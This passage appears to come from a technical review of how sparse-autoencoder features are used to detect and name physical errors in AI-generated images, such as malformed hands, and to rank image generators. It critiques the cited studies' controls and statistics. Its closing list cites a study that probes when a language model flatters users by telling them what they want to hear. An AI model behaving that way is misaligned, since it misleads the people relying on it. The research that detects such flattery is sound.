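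Nobody seems to have made this comparison for physical errors, although the labels exist. One could calculate the $F_1$ between every plausibility feature and the hand errors marked in GenBlemish-27K. The disagreements would have to be checked by eye, because labels can be wrong too. Klotz and colleagues found a clearly mislabelled bird among the top pictures for the label "striped breast".

### Checking the scores

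A good score for names should fall when the features are meaningless. Klotz and colleagues calculated several scores for trained SAEs, and for an untrained SAE and random activations as controls. Their $F_1$ match was clearly lower for both controls. One popular measure, which checks whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble each other, hardly changed. Another, which checks whether pictures keep the same neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

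Even the $F_1$ match needs a baseline. An untrained SAE's $F_1$ rises steadily with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary has more features that match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. Korznikov and colleagues use random baselines for the same purpose in language models.

The simplest control for written names is to shuffle them. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions of the image squares, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so their score does at least depend on whether the caption matches. LanSE's human test has no control of this kind. A few hundred extra judgments would have been enough to add one, by showing annotators the same pictures with names from other features in the same category. The 93.2% would be strong evidence if annotators accepted 20% of the swapped names,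 but would mean very little if they accepted 80%.

### Repairing the hand

All these tests look for a correlation between a name and a feature's activations. A causal test changes one thing in the picture and checks whether the activation changes. If feature 104 responds to distorted anatomy, repairing the player's hand should make the feature inactive.

The invented features A and B from the discussion of naming show why one edit isn't enough. Both are most active on tennis players with malformed hands, but A responds mainly to tennis and B mainly to the hands. Repairing the hand lowers A's activation from 1.5 to 0.5 and B's from 1.5 to 0. Moving the player to a garden party, with the hand still malformed, lowers A's to 0 and B's to 0.5. One should therefore make both edits and check how much the activation changes, as well as whether the feature is still active. With a top-k dictionary,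 it is best to read the activation before the top-k rule is applied, since otherwise a feature may become inactive only because the edit strengthened another one.

In a large experiment of this type, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator, FLUX.2, to edit one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. This gave 2,933 usable image pairs for birds and 2,534 for scenes. They then checked whether the features matched to that attribute or object became active or inactive as expected. For example, if removing an umbrella makes the umbrella features inactive in 60 of 100 pairs and active in 5, the score is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

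A good match with the labels didn't guarantee a good score on the edits. For top-k SAEs on the bird pictures, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, most designs also got worse on the edits at the largest sizes, though their label match held up or improved. Matryoshka SAEs had lower edit scores than the other designs on the scenes. These results are a reason for caution about the plausibility dictionary, which is nested like Matryoshka SAEs and has 2,048 features, although the experiment tested whole objects and bird markings rather than errors.

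Features matched to labels that an edit should have left alone also changed in about 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Either the edits altered something else or the features were less specific than their labels. So when a feature changes after a repair, it helps to count how many unrelated features changed too.

### Removing the feature

The other kind of causal test changes the feature instead of the picture. Stevens and colleagues encode an image's activations as features, change one of them, and decode the result. They then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the edit is the only difference, and compare the model's outputs before and after. They report that changing features for bird markings predictably changes which species a classifier chooses. In a model that labels each region of a picture, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without changing the labels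 for the rest of the scene.

These experiments are good evidence for names because the outputs are specific. If a feature called "sand" affected only the grass, its name would obviously be wrong. The plausibility classifier, however, has a single output, so removing an active feature that counts towards "error" lowers the score whether the feature represents malformed hands, tennis or paintings.

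If the classifier's last step is linear, the size of the drop is the feature's effect on the verdict, which can be calculated without an experiment. The removal test can therefore show that the classifier uses a feature, but not that the feature's name is true.

The edited reconstructions of Gu and colleagues show a feature's effect, but the edits don't always work. The target feature moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time for features of the whole image, but only 64.4% for features of individual patches, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Their decoder also starts from patch activations, so it couldn't turn the plausibility pipeline's single embedding back into a picture.

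### A protocol for one error feature

Putting the useful parts of these tests together gives a fairly demanding check that is still practical for a single feature. For feature 104, it could go like this:

1. **Turn the name into yes-or-no questions.** Feature 104 needs two: "Does the picture show tennis?" and "Does anyone in it have a malformed body?"
2. **Collect 100 pictures for each combination of answers.** They should come from the same generators and be new to the classifier and the transcoder. Nobody should choose them by activation, because that would hide the errors that the feature misses.
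3. **Match correct pictures with faulty ones.** As many of the correct pictures as possible should be repaired versions of the faulty ones. Klotz and colleagues rejected 36% of their object removals even after an automatic check had passed them. At that rate, 100 usable repairs take about 160 attempts, and hands may be harder.
4. **Have people answer the questions blind.** Three people who did not build the system should see the pictures in random order, without the feature's name or activations. Their agreement should be reported with a correction for chance.
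5. **Use a separate grader.** A multimodal model from another developer gets the name and a matched pair, and predicts which picture activates the feature more. It then does the same with the name of a different feature, as a control.
6. **Calculate precision and recall for each part of the name.** The activation threshold should be fixed in advance.

The table uses invented numbers to show how three different features might activate. All three could be named "tennis players with distorted anatomies". The last three rows give precision and then recall.

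| | Detects tennis | Detects malformed bodies | Detects malformed tennis players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on tennis, malformed body (of 100) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Active on tennis, normal body (of 100) | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Active on no tennis, malformed body (of 100) | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| Active on no tennis, normal body (of 100) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| "Tennis" | 96%, 85% | 52%, 49% | 92%, 49% |
| "Malformed body" | 53%, 48% | 93%, 88% | 90%, 48% |
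| "Malformed tennis player" | 51%, 90% | 48%, 90% | 85%, 90% |

All three features are active on 90 of the 100 malformed tennis players, so their top 20 pictures might well look alike. But each feature has only one name with both high precision and high recall. With 100 pictures in a group, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it easily from 8%.

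Precision, like the wrong ratio, depends on the mix of pictures, so it needs adjusting before anyone uses the feature on a real generator. If only one in ten of a new generator's tennis pictures has a malformed body, the feature in the last column would be active on 90 of 100 malformed players and 72 of 900 normal ones, giving a precision of 56%.

With three people each viewing 400 pictures, the protocol needs 1,200 viewings for one feature, about a ninth as many as the judgments in LanSE's test. The pictures and answers would also work for any other feature whose name concerns tennis or malformed bodies, so the work per feature should fall quickly.

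## Ranking image generators by their error features

Tang and colleagues also use their dictionary to compare generators. They count the relevant features that are active on each generated image and average over the images:

$$\text{error count} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left|\{i : f_i(x_j) > \theta \ \text{and}\ M_i \ge 0.95\}\right|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $M_i$ is again the wrong ratio of feature $i$. A lower count should mean fewer physical errors.

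| Generator | Error count |
|---|---|
| FLUX | 38.0 |
| Kolors | 40.8 |
| Stable-Cascade | 43.1 |
| SDXL-large | 46.8 |
| SDXL-medium | 48.7 |
| DALL-E3 | 49.8 |
| SDXL-base | 53.1 |
| SDXL-turbo | 74.2 |

The results cover 5,000 test images, but it isn't clear whether that is the total or the number per generator. If it is the total, each generator has about 625 images. If the standard deviation were 20 features per image, the gap of 1.1 between SDXL-medium and DALL-E3 would be about one standard error, so their order could easily be due to chance. The gap between FLUX and SDXL-turbo is far too large to be due to chance.

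Tang and colleagues also show sample images from each generator and say these confirm that the counts match human perception. But they chose the samples themselves and report no human ratings of them.

### What a count of 38 means

About 328 of the dictionary's 2,048 features are relevant, and each of these is supposed to respond almost only to images with errors. Yet the average image from the best generator activates 38 of them, or 12%.

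The number is partly a result of the dictionary's settings. Up to 256 features can be active on an image. If all 256 are active, and relevant features are as likely to be among them as any others, the expected count is

$$328 \times \frac{256}{2{,}048} = 41.$$

FLUX, Kolors and Stable-Cascade are all within about three of this count. LanSE allows at most 32 active features, so no generator could have scored above 32. The count therefore means little by itself, and only the differences between generators could be informative.

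It is still possible to work out what 38 implies if the features have kept their selectivity. On the 3,410 annotated images, a feature needs to be at least 6.7 times as likely to be active on an error image as on a plausible one to count as relevant. Let $e$ be the share of FLUX images that contain errors, $A$ the average count on those images and $B$ the average count on the correct ones. Then

$$38 = eA + (1-e)B, \qquad A \ge 6.7\,B.$$

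| Share of FLUX images with errors | Average count on images with errors | Average count on correct images |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | at least 82 | at most 12 |
| 74% | at least 49 | at most 7 |
| 95% | at least 40 | at most 6 |

The 37% in the first row is a real figure from *MagicMirror*, whose annotators found artifacts in 37.0% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, the version of FLUX that Tang and colleagues cite. The prompts were different, but it still seems unlikely that nearly all FLUX images contain errors.

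In every row, an image with errors activates at least 40 error features on average, but annotators for GenBlemish-27K marked fewer than five faulty regions per image. Either many of the features are duplicates that respond to the same mistake, or the features are much less selective on new images, or both. They could be less selective because some passed the 95% threshold by luck or because they respond to subjects such as tennis.

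Duplicates can change a ranking as well as inflate it. Suppose that a malformed hand activates 40 features and a garbled sign activates 5:

| | Images with malformed hands | Images with garbled signs | Images with either error | Error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 30% | 10% | 37% | 12.5 |
| Generator B | 10% | 60% | 64% | 7.0 |

The third column assumes that the two errors occur independently. Generator B gets the better score even though it makes many more faulty images. Counting each group of related features only once would reduce this problem.

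### Three missing controls

The most useful control would be the error count for generated images that people have checked and found correct. For FLUX, this count should be 12 or less if the features are selective and the error rate is at least 37%. If it is close to 38, the features aren't detecting errors. A hundred correct images would be enough to distinguish these two cases. They need to be new images, because the 888 plausible images in the annotated set probably helped determine which features count as relevant, which would make their error count low by construction.

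The error count for ordinary photographs would also help. A high count would show that something is wrong, but a low count would be weaker evidence that nothing is, since the features may be inactive on any photograph.

The third control is to have people judge what share of each generator's images are faulty. If they checked 200 images from each of the eight generators, each share would have a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. Comparing these shares with the error counts would show whether generators with higher counts make more faulty images.

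For LanSE, Tang and colleagues ran a version of the first control. Two annotators sorted 3,000 generated images by whether they contained each type of problem, and images without physical errors had significantly lower plausibility scores than images with them. This is encouraging, although the paper illustrates the result with its visual realism score and doesn't give the size of the difference for plausibility. They don't report a similar test for the Matryoshka count. Their 2026 poster repeats the same eight numbers without adding photographs or newer generators.

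### Which generators did they test?

The "SDXL-medium" and "SDXL-large" in the ranking are probably Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has released those two models, as well as SDXL base and SDXL Turbo, but apparently no SDXL-medium or SDXL-large. One example image in the LanSE paper is also labeled "stable-diffusion-3.5-medium", which isn't on the list of eight generators. The references don't confirm this, because both papers cite SDEdit, an earlier image-editing method, for all four "SDXL" models.

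"DALL-E3" is a bigger problem, because the model both papers cite isn't OpenAI's DALL·E 3. They cite a page on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The page, *DALL•E 3 XL LoRA v2*, describes the model as "a test model very similar to" DALL·E 3. A LoRA is a set of small changes to the weights of an existing model. ehristoforu's *dalle-3-xl-v2* provides a single 458 MB file of such changes with the tag "stable-diffusion", and the "XL" in the name suggests that they are meant for SDXL.

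Tang and colleagues may have used OpenAI's generator and cited the wrong page, but unless they confirm that, 49.8 is not a reliable score for DALL·E 3. If they used the LoRA, its style may have raised the count. The example prompts on its page include a 3D render of Yoshi and an anime drawing of Goku, and the dictionary's relevant features seem to include some for style, such as feature 648.

If these guesses are right, six of the eight generators are Stability AI models or adaptations of them, and none is a closed commercial model. These generators are a narrow test of a method that should also work on closed models, and they date from 2023 and 2024.

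### Two rankings that disagree

LanSE's plausibility score is also an average number of active features, counted among the 383 that LanSE assigns to physical errors. Tang and colleagues used it to rank generators with the same eight names. FLUX came first in both rankings. SDXL-medium came second and SDXL-large third in LanSE's ranking, but by error count SDXL-large is fourth and SDXL-medium fifth, behind Kolors and Stable-Cascade.

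The human artifact rates in *MagicMirror* allow a partial check, assuming that the two models really are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Generator | Human artifact rate | Error count |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 37.0% | 38.0 |
| Kolors | 51.5% | 40.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 58.5% | 46.8 (Large), 48.7 (Medium) |

The error count ranks these generators in the same order as the annotators did, while LanSE ranks Stable Diffusion 3.5 ahead of Kolors. This is weak evidence for the newer method, since a random ordering of three generators would match the annotators' order one time in six. The annotators also looked for somewhat different things, including wrong colours and proportions.

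The sizes of the differences match less well. Kolors has 39% more faulty images than FLUX but only a 7% higher error count. If the features were selective and behaved the same way on both generators, Kolors's error count should have been at least 48.

LanSE's ranking may partly reflect style. Some of its distortion features are named after styles, and SDXL-medium and SDXL-large were also the two best generators on its separate score for visual realism. The Matryoshka count could have the same problem, but SDXL-medium ranks fifth on it, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on photorealism alone.

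Both rankings also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. Tang and colleagues varied this threshold for LanSE and plotted the scores of two generators. The Matryoshka paper doesn't report its threshold or the effect of changing it. Recalculating all eight counts at several thresholds would take little work, and any generators that changed places would have to be treated as tied.

### Do generators make different errors?

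Tang and colleagues also used LanSE to test whether generators resemble one another. They made 6,000 images with each of six generators and correlated the feature activations of each pair. The average correlation was 0.74 for features that concern content or style and 0.31 for features that signal artifacts or physical errors. They conclude that generators converge in what they depict but fail in different ways.

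The high correlation for content is to be expected if the generators received the same captions, because a caption about tennis should activate tennis features whichever generator produces the image. If the analysis used the version of LanSE that takes both the caption and the image as input, the shared captions would also raise the correlation directly.

The low correlation for errors could mean that generators have different weaknesses, but it could also come from noise, which lowers a correlation even when two generators have the same weaknesses. Whether a generator gives a tennis player six fingers depends partly on the random numbers it starts from, so the same generator may draw the hand correctly on a second attempt. Features that detect errors unreliably would add more noise.

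One could measure the noise by running each generator twice on the same captions. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between generators A and B, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the correlations between two runs of the same generator, the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}.$$

The observed correlation of 0.31 between generators is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly two runs of the same generator correlate on error features. If two runs correlate at only 0.35, the corrected value is 0.89, and the generators fail in nearly the same way. If two runs correlate at 0.80, the corrected value is 0.39, and the paper's conclusion is probably right.

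If generators fail differently, a developer most needs to know which errors each one makes, and a single error count doesn't show that. Tang and colleagues say that their benchmark gives specific explanations as well as error frequencies, but the published results contain only one total per generator. They don't show whether SDXL-turbo's high count comes from hands, lettering or style. Style is a plausible source, because in the LanSE analysis SDXL-turbo had the lowest average correlation with the other generators on style features, at 0.51.

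### How plausible are current generators?

The flawed pictures in *SalArt-VQA* come mostly from newer generators: Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein]. These pictures were chosen because they were flawed, so they don't show how often the generators fail.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and FLUX 2 Max, on the same prompts. A judge model scored each image on up to 56 criteria, giving 0 for a clear defect, 60 for no defect and 100 for excellence. The judge was trained on more than 130,000 images graded by professional annotators.

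The best average score was 20.9 for anatomical fidelity and 31.9 for physical logic. If no image scored 100, an average of 20.9 means that 35% of the images scored 60 and the other 65% had a clear defect. If every image without a clear defect scored 100, then 79% had one. So the best generator failed on anatomy in 65% to 79% of the images where the criterion applied. For physical logic, the range is 47% to 68%.

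These rates shouldn't be compared with the 37% for FLUX.1-dev in *MagicMirror*. Even the best generator of 2026 has a much higher rate than that 2024 model, probably because the prompts were harder or the judge was stricter. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the judge and human experts, but that doesn't show that the judge's failure rates are right. They also compared only overall rankings and rankings for five broad groups of criteria, not for anatomy on its own. They work for Alibaba, which makes three of the generators, but those came 5th, 12th and 16th, so there is no obvious favouritism.

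Anatomy therefore still seems to be a serious weakness. Lettering has improved more, at least in the best generators. GPT Image 2 scored above 84 for text layout, and a few generators scored above 60 for text accuracy, while weaker ones often scored below 35. The benchmark's 18 generators include none from Tang and colleagues' ranking, so it can't show how far newer generators have improved on those. *MagicMirror* also reports significant artifacts from GPT-image-1, an earlier OpenAI generator.

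### Fixed features and new kinds of error

The mix of errors will change as generators change, but the dictionary's features and their names stay the same, so a new kind of error can't get its own feature. It may activate an existing feature and be misnamed, or activate none of the error features and not be counted.

A generator could appear to improve without becoming more reliable if the dictionary lacks features for some errors. Suppose it has features for malformed hands but none for impossible reflections. An old generator gets hands wrong in 60% of its images and reflections in 5%. A new one gets hands wrong in 20% and reflections in 50%. If the errors are independent, the share of faulty images barely changes, from 62% to 60%, but the measured error count falls by two-thirds because it includes only hands.

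Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for LanSE. They write that entirely new types of error require retraining and suggest Matryoshka Transcoders as a way to add features. The training is quick, but people would first have to annotate images from the new generators. Every older generator would then have to be rescored, because counts from different dictionaries aren't comparable. Benchmarks with fixed prompts also become outdated, and Li and colleagues plan to keep replacing theirs.

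### Using the features to improve a generator

Using the features to improve a generator would be the most convincing demonstration, but both papers leave this to future work. One could reward a generator for producing images with few active error features, or remove the worst images from its training data.

A generator could lower its count without drawing anything more accurately. For example, it could avoid tennis courts if feature 104 detects tennis, or paintings if feature 648 detects paintings. *MagicMirror* describes a similar problem in training a model to detect artifacts. The model might have learned to call every image with hands faulty, so its training data included extra examples of correctly drawn hands.

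A fair experiment would be to train one copy of a generator with the error features and another with the same number of randomly chosen features. People who don't know which copy made which image would then compare the two on the same prompts. They would need to check both that the images still show the people the prompt asked for, such as tennis players, and that those people have the right number of fingers.

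## Other ways to find and name failures

The pipeline needs annotators, a classifier, a dictionary and a multimodal model to name an error. Several other methods leave out one or more of these, and some find failures that the pipeline can't.

### Asking a multimodal model directly

The simplest method is to show a multimodal model a picture and ask whether the picture contains a physical error. The model can return a verdict and a description, such as "the player's right hand has six fingers". This takes no training, and a developer needs annotations only to check the answers.

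Tang and colleagues compared six multimodal models with LanSE on the 3,410 annotated pictures, and LanSE had the highest accuracy. Their comparison leaves out the scores for always giving the same answer, so the table below adds them, along with limits on balanced accuracy. If a system flags a share $s$ of the error pictures and accepts a share $c$ of the plausible ones, its accuracy is $0.74s + 0.26c$ and its balanced accuracy is $(s + c)/2$. Different values of $s$ and $c$ can give the same accuracy, so each accuracy allows a range of balanced accuracies.

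| System | Accuracy | Lowest possible balanced accuracy | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanSE | 76.6% | 55.1% | 84.2% |
| Always "error" | 74.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 48.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.5% | 23.3% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.2% | 22.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.7% | 19.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.6% | 19.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.7% | 18.7% | 51.1% |
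| Always "no error" | 26.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The five weakest models did very poorly on this test. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled every plausible picture correctly, it caught only 3.6% of the errors. Tang and colleagues write that these models consistently missed extra fingers and impossible joints, so they probably answered "no error" nearly every time.

The result for GPT-4o is much less clear. It scored lower than answering "error" every time would have, but its range overlaps almost entirely with LanSE's, so it could be better than LanSE at telling errors from plausible pictures. LanSE could have reached 76.6% by catching every error and correctly labeling only 10% of the plausible pictures.

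The test may also have favoured LanSE. Any detector with an adjustable threshold can reach 74.0% on these pictures by labelling them all as errors, so if Tang and colleagues set LanSE's threshold on the same pictures, it would almost certainly score at least that high. The pictures probably come from the annotation loop, in which a classifier on CLIP embeddings selected pictures for people to look at. The test would then include few errors that CLIP fails to encode, which would help LanSE because it also uses CLIP embeddings.

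All six multimodal models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The judge model in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, a specially trained multimodal model, can rank generators much as human experts do, but it was trained on about 38 times as many graded images as this test contains.

The pipeline also depends on a multimodal model's ability to recognise errors, such as malformed hands, in a feature's top pictures. If the model can't recognise them, its names will be unreliable, and if it can recognise them in a single picture, a developer might as well ask it about each picture. The pipeline is most useful when the model misses a bad hand in one picture but notices the pattern in 20.

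Decomposing the classifier can also save money on large collections. Naming 2,048 features takes two requests per feature, each with 20 pictures, so the model processes about 82,000 pictures. Asking the model about each picture directly is cheaper for collections smaller than that, because it processes each picture only once.

Direct questions are clearly better for finding rare errors, because a model can report a floating cup even if it appears in only one picture out of 10,000. But the answers come as separate sentences, so someone has to decide that "six fingers", "an extra digit" and "a malformed hand" belong together before counting them, whereas a feature groups its pictures from the start.

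### Comparing generated pictures with real ones

Error annotations can't show what a generator leaves out. If a generator never draws bird feeders, for example, every garden it draws may still be plausible, leaving annotators no error to mark.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for omissions of this kind without a plausibility classifier or any annotations. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and gave the captions to four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They passed the real and generated images through DINOv2 and then an SAE with 32,000 features.

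For each feature $k$, they compared its average activation on the generated images, $g_k$, with its average on the real images, $r_k$:

$$\delta(k) = \sigma(g_k - r_k).$$

A $\delta$ of 0.5 means that the feature's averages on real and generated images are equal. The feature counts as suppressed if $\delta$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. For example, if a bird-feeder feature averages 3 on real images and 0.5 on generated ones, $\delta$ is $\sigma(-2.5)$, or 0.08, so the generator suppresses bird feeders. FID also compares averages over two sets of images, but this method gives a separate result for each feature.

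The suppressed features included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. None of the four generators reproduced solid white on documents, even when the caption specified it. Kandinsky failed to draw a pan that the other three drew correctly. The exaggerated features included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Suppression was more common than exaggeration in all four generators.

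The method can also show the effect of further training. Bohacek and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one with extra training on human preferences. Images from the version with extra training typically had features closer to those of the matching real images.

Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. A feature's $\delta$ falls below 0.1 only if its average activation is at least 2.2 lower on generated images than on real ones, because $\sigma(-2.2)$ is about 0.1. A feature that is active on 1% of real images with a strength of 20 averages only 0.2, so even a generator that never draws it would get a $\delta$ of 0.45. As written, the formula can detect the suppression of common features but not of rare ones. Yet Bohacek and colleagues found larger differences for rare features, so they may have rescaled the activations or averaged them differently.

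Chance could also produce some of the differences for rare features. If a feature appears in 5 of every 10,000 natural images and a generator draws it at the same rate, there is a 0.7% chance that none of the generator's 10,000 images will show it. Among 32,000 features that rare, about 216 would be missing by chance.

The correlations between generators have a similar problem. The $\delta$ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlate at 0.82 with those for version 2.1, and at 0.41 and 0.46 with those for PixArt and Kandinsky. Every $\delta$ subtracts the same averages for the real images, so noise in those averages shifts the values for all four generators in the same direction and raises the correlations. Using a different set of real images for each generator would avoid this.

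A suppressed feature doesn't always indicate a flaw in the generator either. Web captions often leave things out, and a caption like "our garden in spring" gives the generator no information about a bird feeder in the photograph. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that noisy captions explain some of the largest differences between individual images. A close match isn't always a good sign, since they also found images with almost no difference, apparently because the generator had copied a template from its training data.

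The method isn't well suited to finding malformed hands, the paper's opening example of what generators get wrong. By the paper's formula, each decoder vector is a weighted average of features from real images, which almost never show six fingers. A malformed hand would probably activate the ordinary hand feature, perhaps a little more weakly. The comparison could then suggest that the generator draws too few hands, even though it draws many malformed ones.

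The features also have no written names. The researchers built a web tool that shows the real and generated images for each feature, and the user judges from them what the feature represents. The naming step of the plausibility pipeline could be added fairly easily, with the same risk of inaccurate names.

### Describing the difference between two sets

A multimodal model can also compare two sets of pictures and describe the difference without a dictionary. The doctoral thesis *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) presents two such systems, VisDiff and CompCon.

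VisDiff uses the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe each picture in two sets. GPT-4 then reads a random sample of captions from both sets and proposes phrases that might be truer of one set than of the other. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits every picture, and VisDiff ranks the phrases by how well these scores separate the sets. It measures this with AUROC, the probability that a random picture from the first set scores higher than a random picture from the second.

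This ranking step is a useful safeguard against descriptions that fit both sets equally well. For example, "Everyday objects and scenes" passed LanSE's filter but would have an AUROC near 50%.

Dunlap tested VisDiff on pairs of sets with a known difference, and also swapped some pictures between the sets to test the effect of noise. In one example, one set showed people practising yoga and the other showed people meditating. The top five phrases were all correct when GPT-4 worked from captions. The top two were correct when the proposals came directly from the images, and a version that used embeddings failed. Comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion, VisDiff found that version 2 used more vivid, contrasting colours and more often showed artworks in frames or on stands.

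To find physical errors, one could give VisDiff the 2,522 error pictures as one set and the 888 plausible generated pictures as the other. But BLIP-2 is likely to caption a picture "a man about to serve" whether the man has five fingers or six, so GPT-4 would get no information about the hand. CLIP would also have trouble ranking a phrase about the number of fingers. If the error set contained more tennis than the plausible set, VisDiff would probably return "tennis", which is the same subject shortcut that affects the plausibility classifier. Matching the two sets by subject would remove the shortcut, but the captions would still have to mention the error. A current multimodal model given the pictures directly might do better than BLIP-2 captions.

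CompCon compares two generators on the same prompts to find how their images differ and which prompts lead to the difference. A multimodal model first identifies something that one generator tends to add, such as wet streets. CompCon then describes the prompts that seem to cause it, generates new prompts from that description and checks how many of them produce the difference. It revises the description to increase that share.

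In this way, Dunlap found that PixArt adds wet streets to pictures when the prompt is about desolation or negative emotions in cities, while SD-Lightning doesn't. CompCon also found an age bias in PixArt's pictures of traditional professions and a racial bias in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of people who work in the media. All of these pictures can be free of physical errors, so the plausibility pipeline would have no basis for flagging them.

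CompCon's search for prompts would also help with physical errors. Feature 104's label mentions tennis and distorted anatomy, but CompCon's procedure could test whether malformed hands become more common with prompts about tennis, any racquet sport, or anyone gripping a thin object. The procedure tests each description on newly generated prompts, so a developer would be less likely to rely on a guess based on a few striking pictures.

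CompCon can't find an error that both generators make equally often. Its validation also uses differences that are easy to put into words. For the test set, a language model wrote pairs of prompts, one of which mentions an extra visual attribute, and a single generator drew both. The correct answer is known only if the generator follows the prompt. This works for attributes such as wet streets, but a generator may well draw five fingers when the prompt specifies six.

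Sparse features could replace the proposing step in such comparisons. In the last part of the thesis, Dunlap used SAE features to find differences between collections of text, and these were larger, by a judge model's count, than the differences a language model found without features. This is one of the better arguments for using a dictionary, because a dictionary checks thousands of candidate differences across a whole collection, while a language model can suggest only those it finds in a sample. It is not yet known whether the advantage extends to small visual errors.

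### Features that go with a classifier's mistakes

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses sparse features to explain errors made by a classifier, CLIP, rather than by a generator. It trains an SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP's patch activations, averages each feature over the image and keeps the 300 strongest. A small network then uses these to predict whether CLIP assigned the image to the right category and, if not, whether the cause was an ordinary mistake, a corrupted image or a deliberate attack.

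Ma and colleagues first trained the SAE to reconstruct activations, then trained the prediction network with the SAE frozen, and finally trained both together on examples of failures. The last stage changes the SAE's features. Of the 5% of features with the highest average activation, 25.5% represented a consistent image category afterwards, compared with 18.6% in a standard SAE. That is an improvement, but about three-quarters of these features still didn't represent a consistent category.

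They also compared the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images with the 1,000 most often active on each kind of failure. The number of features that were ambiguous or related to style rather than a specific category was 297 for correct images, 384 for corrupted images and 414 for ordinary mistakes. Blurring an image would activate style features whether or not CLIP misclassified it, so the figure for corrupted images is weak evidence about why CLIP fails. The figure for ordinary mistakes is more convincing because nobody had altered those images.

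Kerrigan and colleagues' SAEfarer lets users choose a predicted and a true category. For a model that sorts news articles, a user can rank features by the share of their activating texts that are about science and technology but that the model labels "Business". The same approach could expose shortcuts in the plausibility classifier.

For the plausibility classifier, the interesting combination would be a prediction of "error" and an annotation of "plausible". Suppose a tennis feature is active on 18 correct generated pictures. If the classifier flags 17 of them but only a third of the other correct pictures, it probably treats tennis as evidence of an error. The wrong ratio can't show this, because it uses the annotations but not the classifier's predictions. The pictures should again be new to the classifier.

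Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five PhD students, who generally found the rankings helpful. Most wanted to see all the features active on one text, and some wanted to study groups of features that activate together. One thought the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool. The rankings show only correlation, so a feature that correlates with mistakes doesn't necessarily cause them.

### Sparse features against plain probes

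If the goal is only to detect errors, training a probe on the original activations may be better. Sparse features are computed from those activations, so they can't add information, though they can make the information in the activations easier for a small network to use.

The FailSAE study offers some support for sparse features. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether CLIP's answer is wrong, on three sets of images. SuperMentor, the strongest alternative in the study, doesn't use an SAE.

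| Input to the prediction network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP activations, no SAE | 77.6% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| SAE features, SAE frozen | 82.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| SAE features, SAE also trained on failures | 93.9% | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| SuperMentor | 91.7% | 80.6% | 77.6% |

In Ma and colleagues' system, the frozen SAE adds only about 5 points, and training the SAE on failures adds another 11 or 12. They conclude that sparse decomposition is essential, but this training also gives the system a very large layer to adjust to the task, so a fair comparison would need an equally large layer without sparsity. The baseline without an SAE also looks weak, since it did worse than all four rival methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

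Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied language models' wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. They tried to separate problems that were beyond the model from ones where a single step had ruined a promising attempt. A classifier on transcoder activations did better than the same classifier on the model's hidden activations. They suspect this is partly because the transcoder supplied 40 to 64 times as many numbers. They did not test a random encoding of the same width, which would have settled whether width contributed to the advantage.

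Width is a serious possibility, given how well the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues predicted concepts.

Most of the other evidence favours plain probes, or at least doesn't favour sparse features:

- **Known features.** *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations for which the true features are known. Probes trained on labelled examples of the most common features reached an average $F_1$ of 0.974, while the best SAE design, a Matryoshka one, reached about 0.88.
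- **Many different tasks.** Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets in 2025 and found that SAE features offered little advantage over ordinary probes. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer SAE design improved on older ones only marginally on the same datasets.
- **Flattery.** *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used probes to detect when a language model tells users what they want to hear. The probe on SAE features was less accurate than the one on raw activations, but it relied on a handful of features with large weights, so it was easier to interpret.

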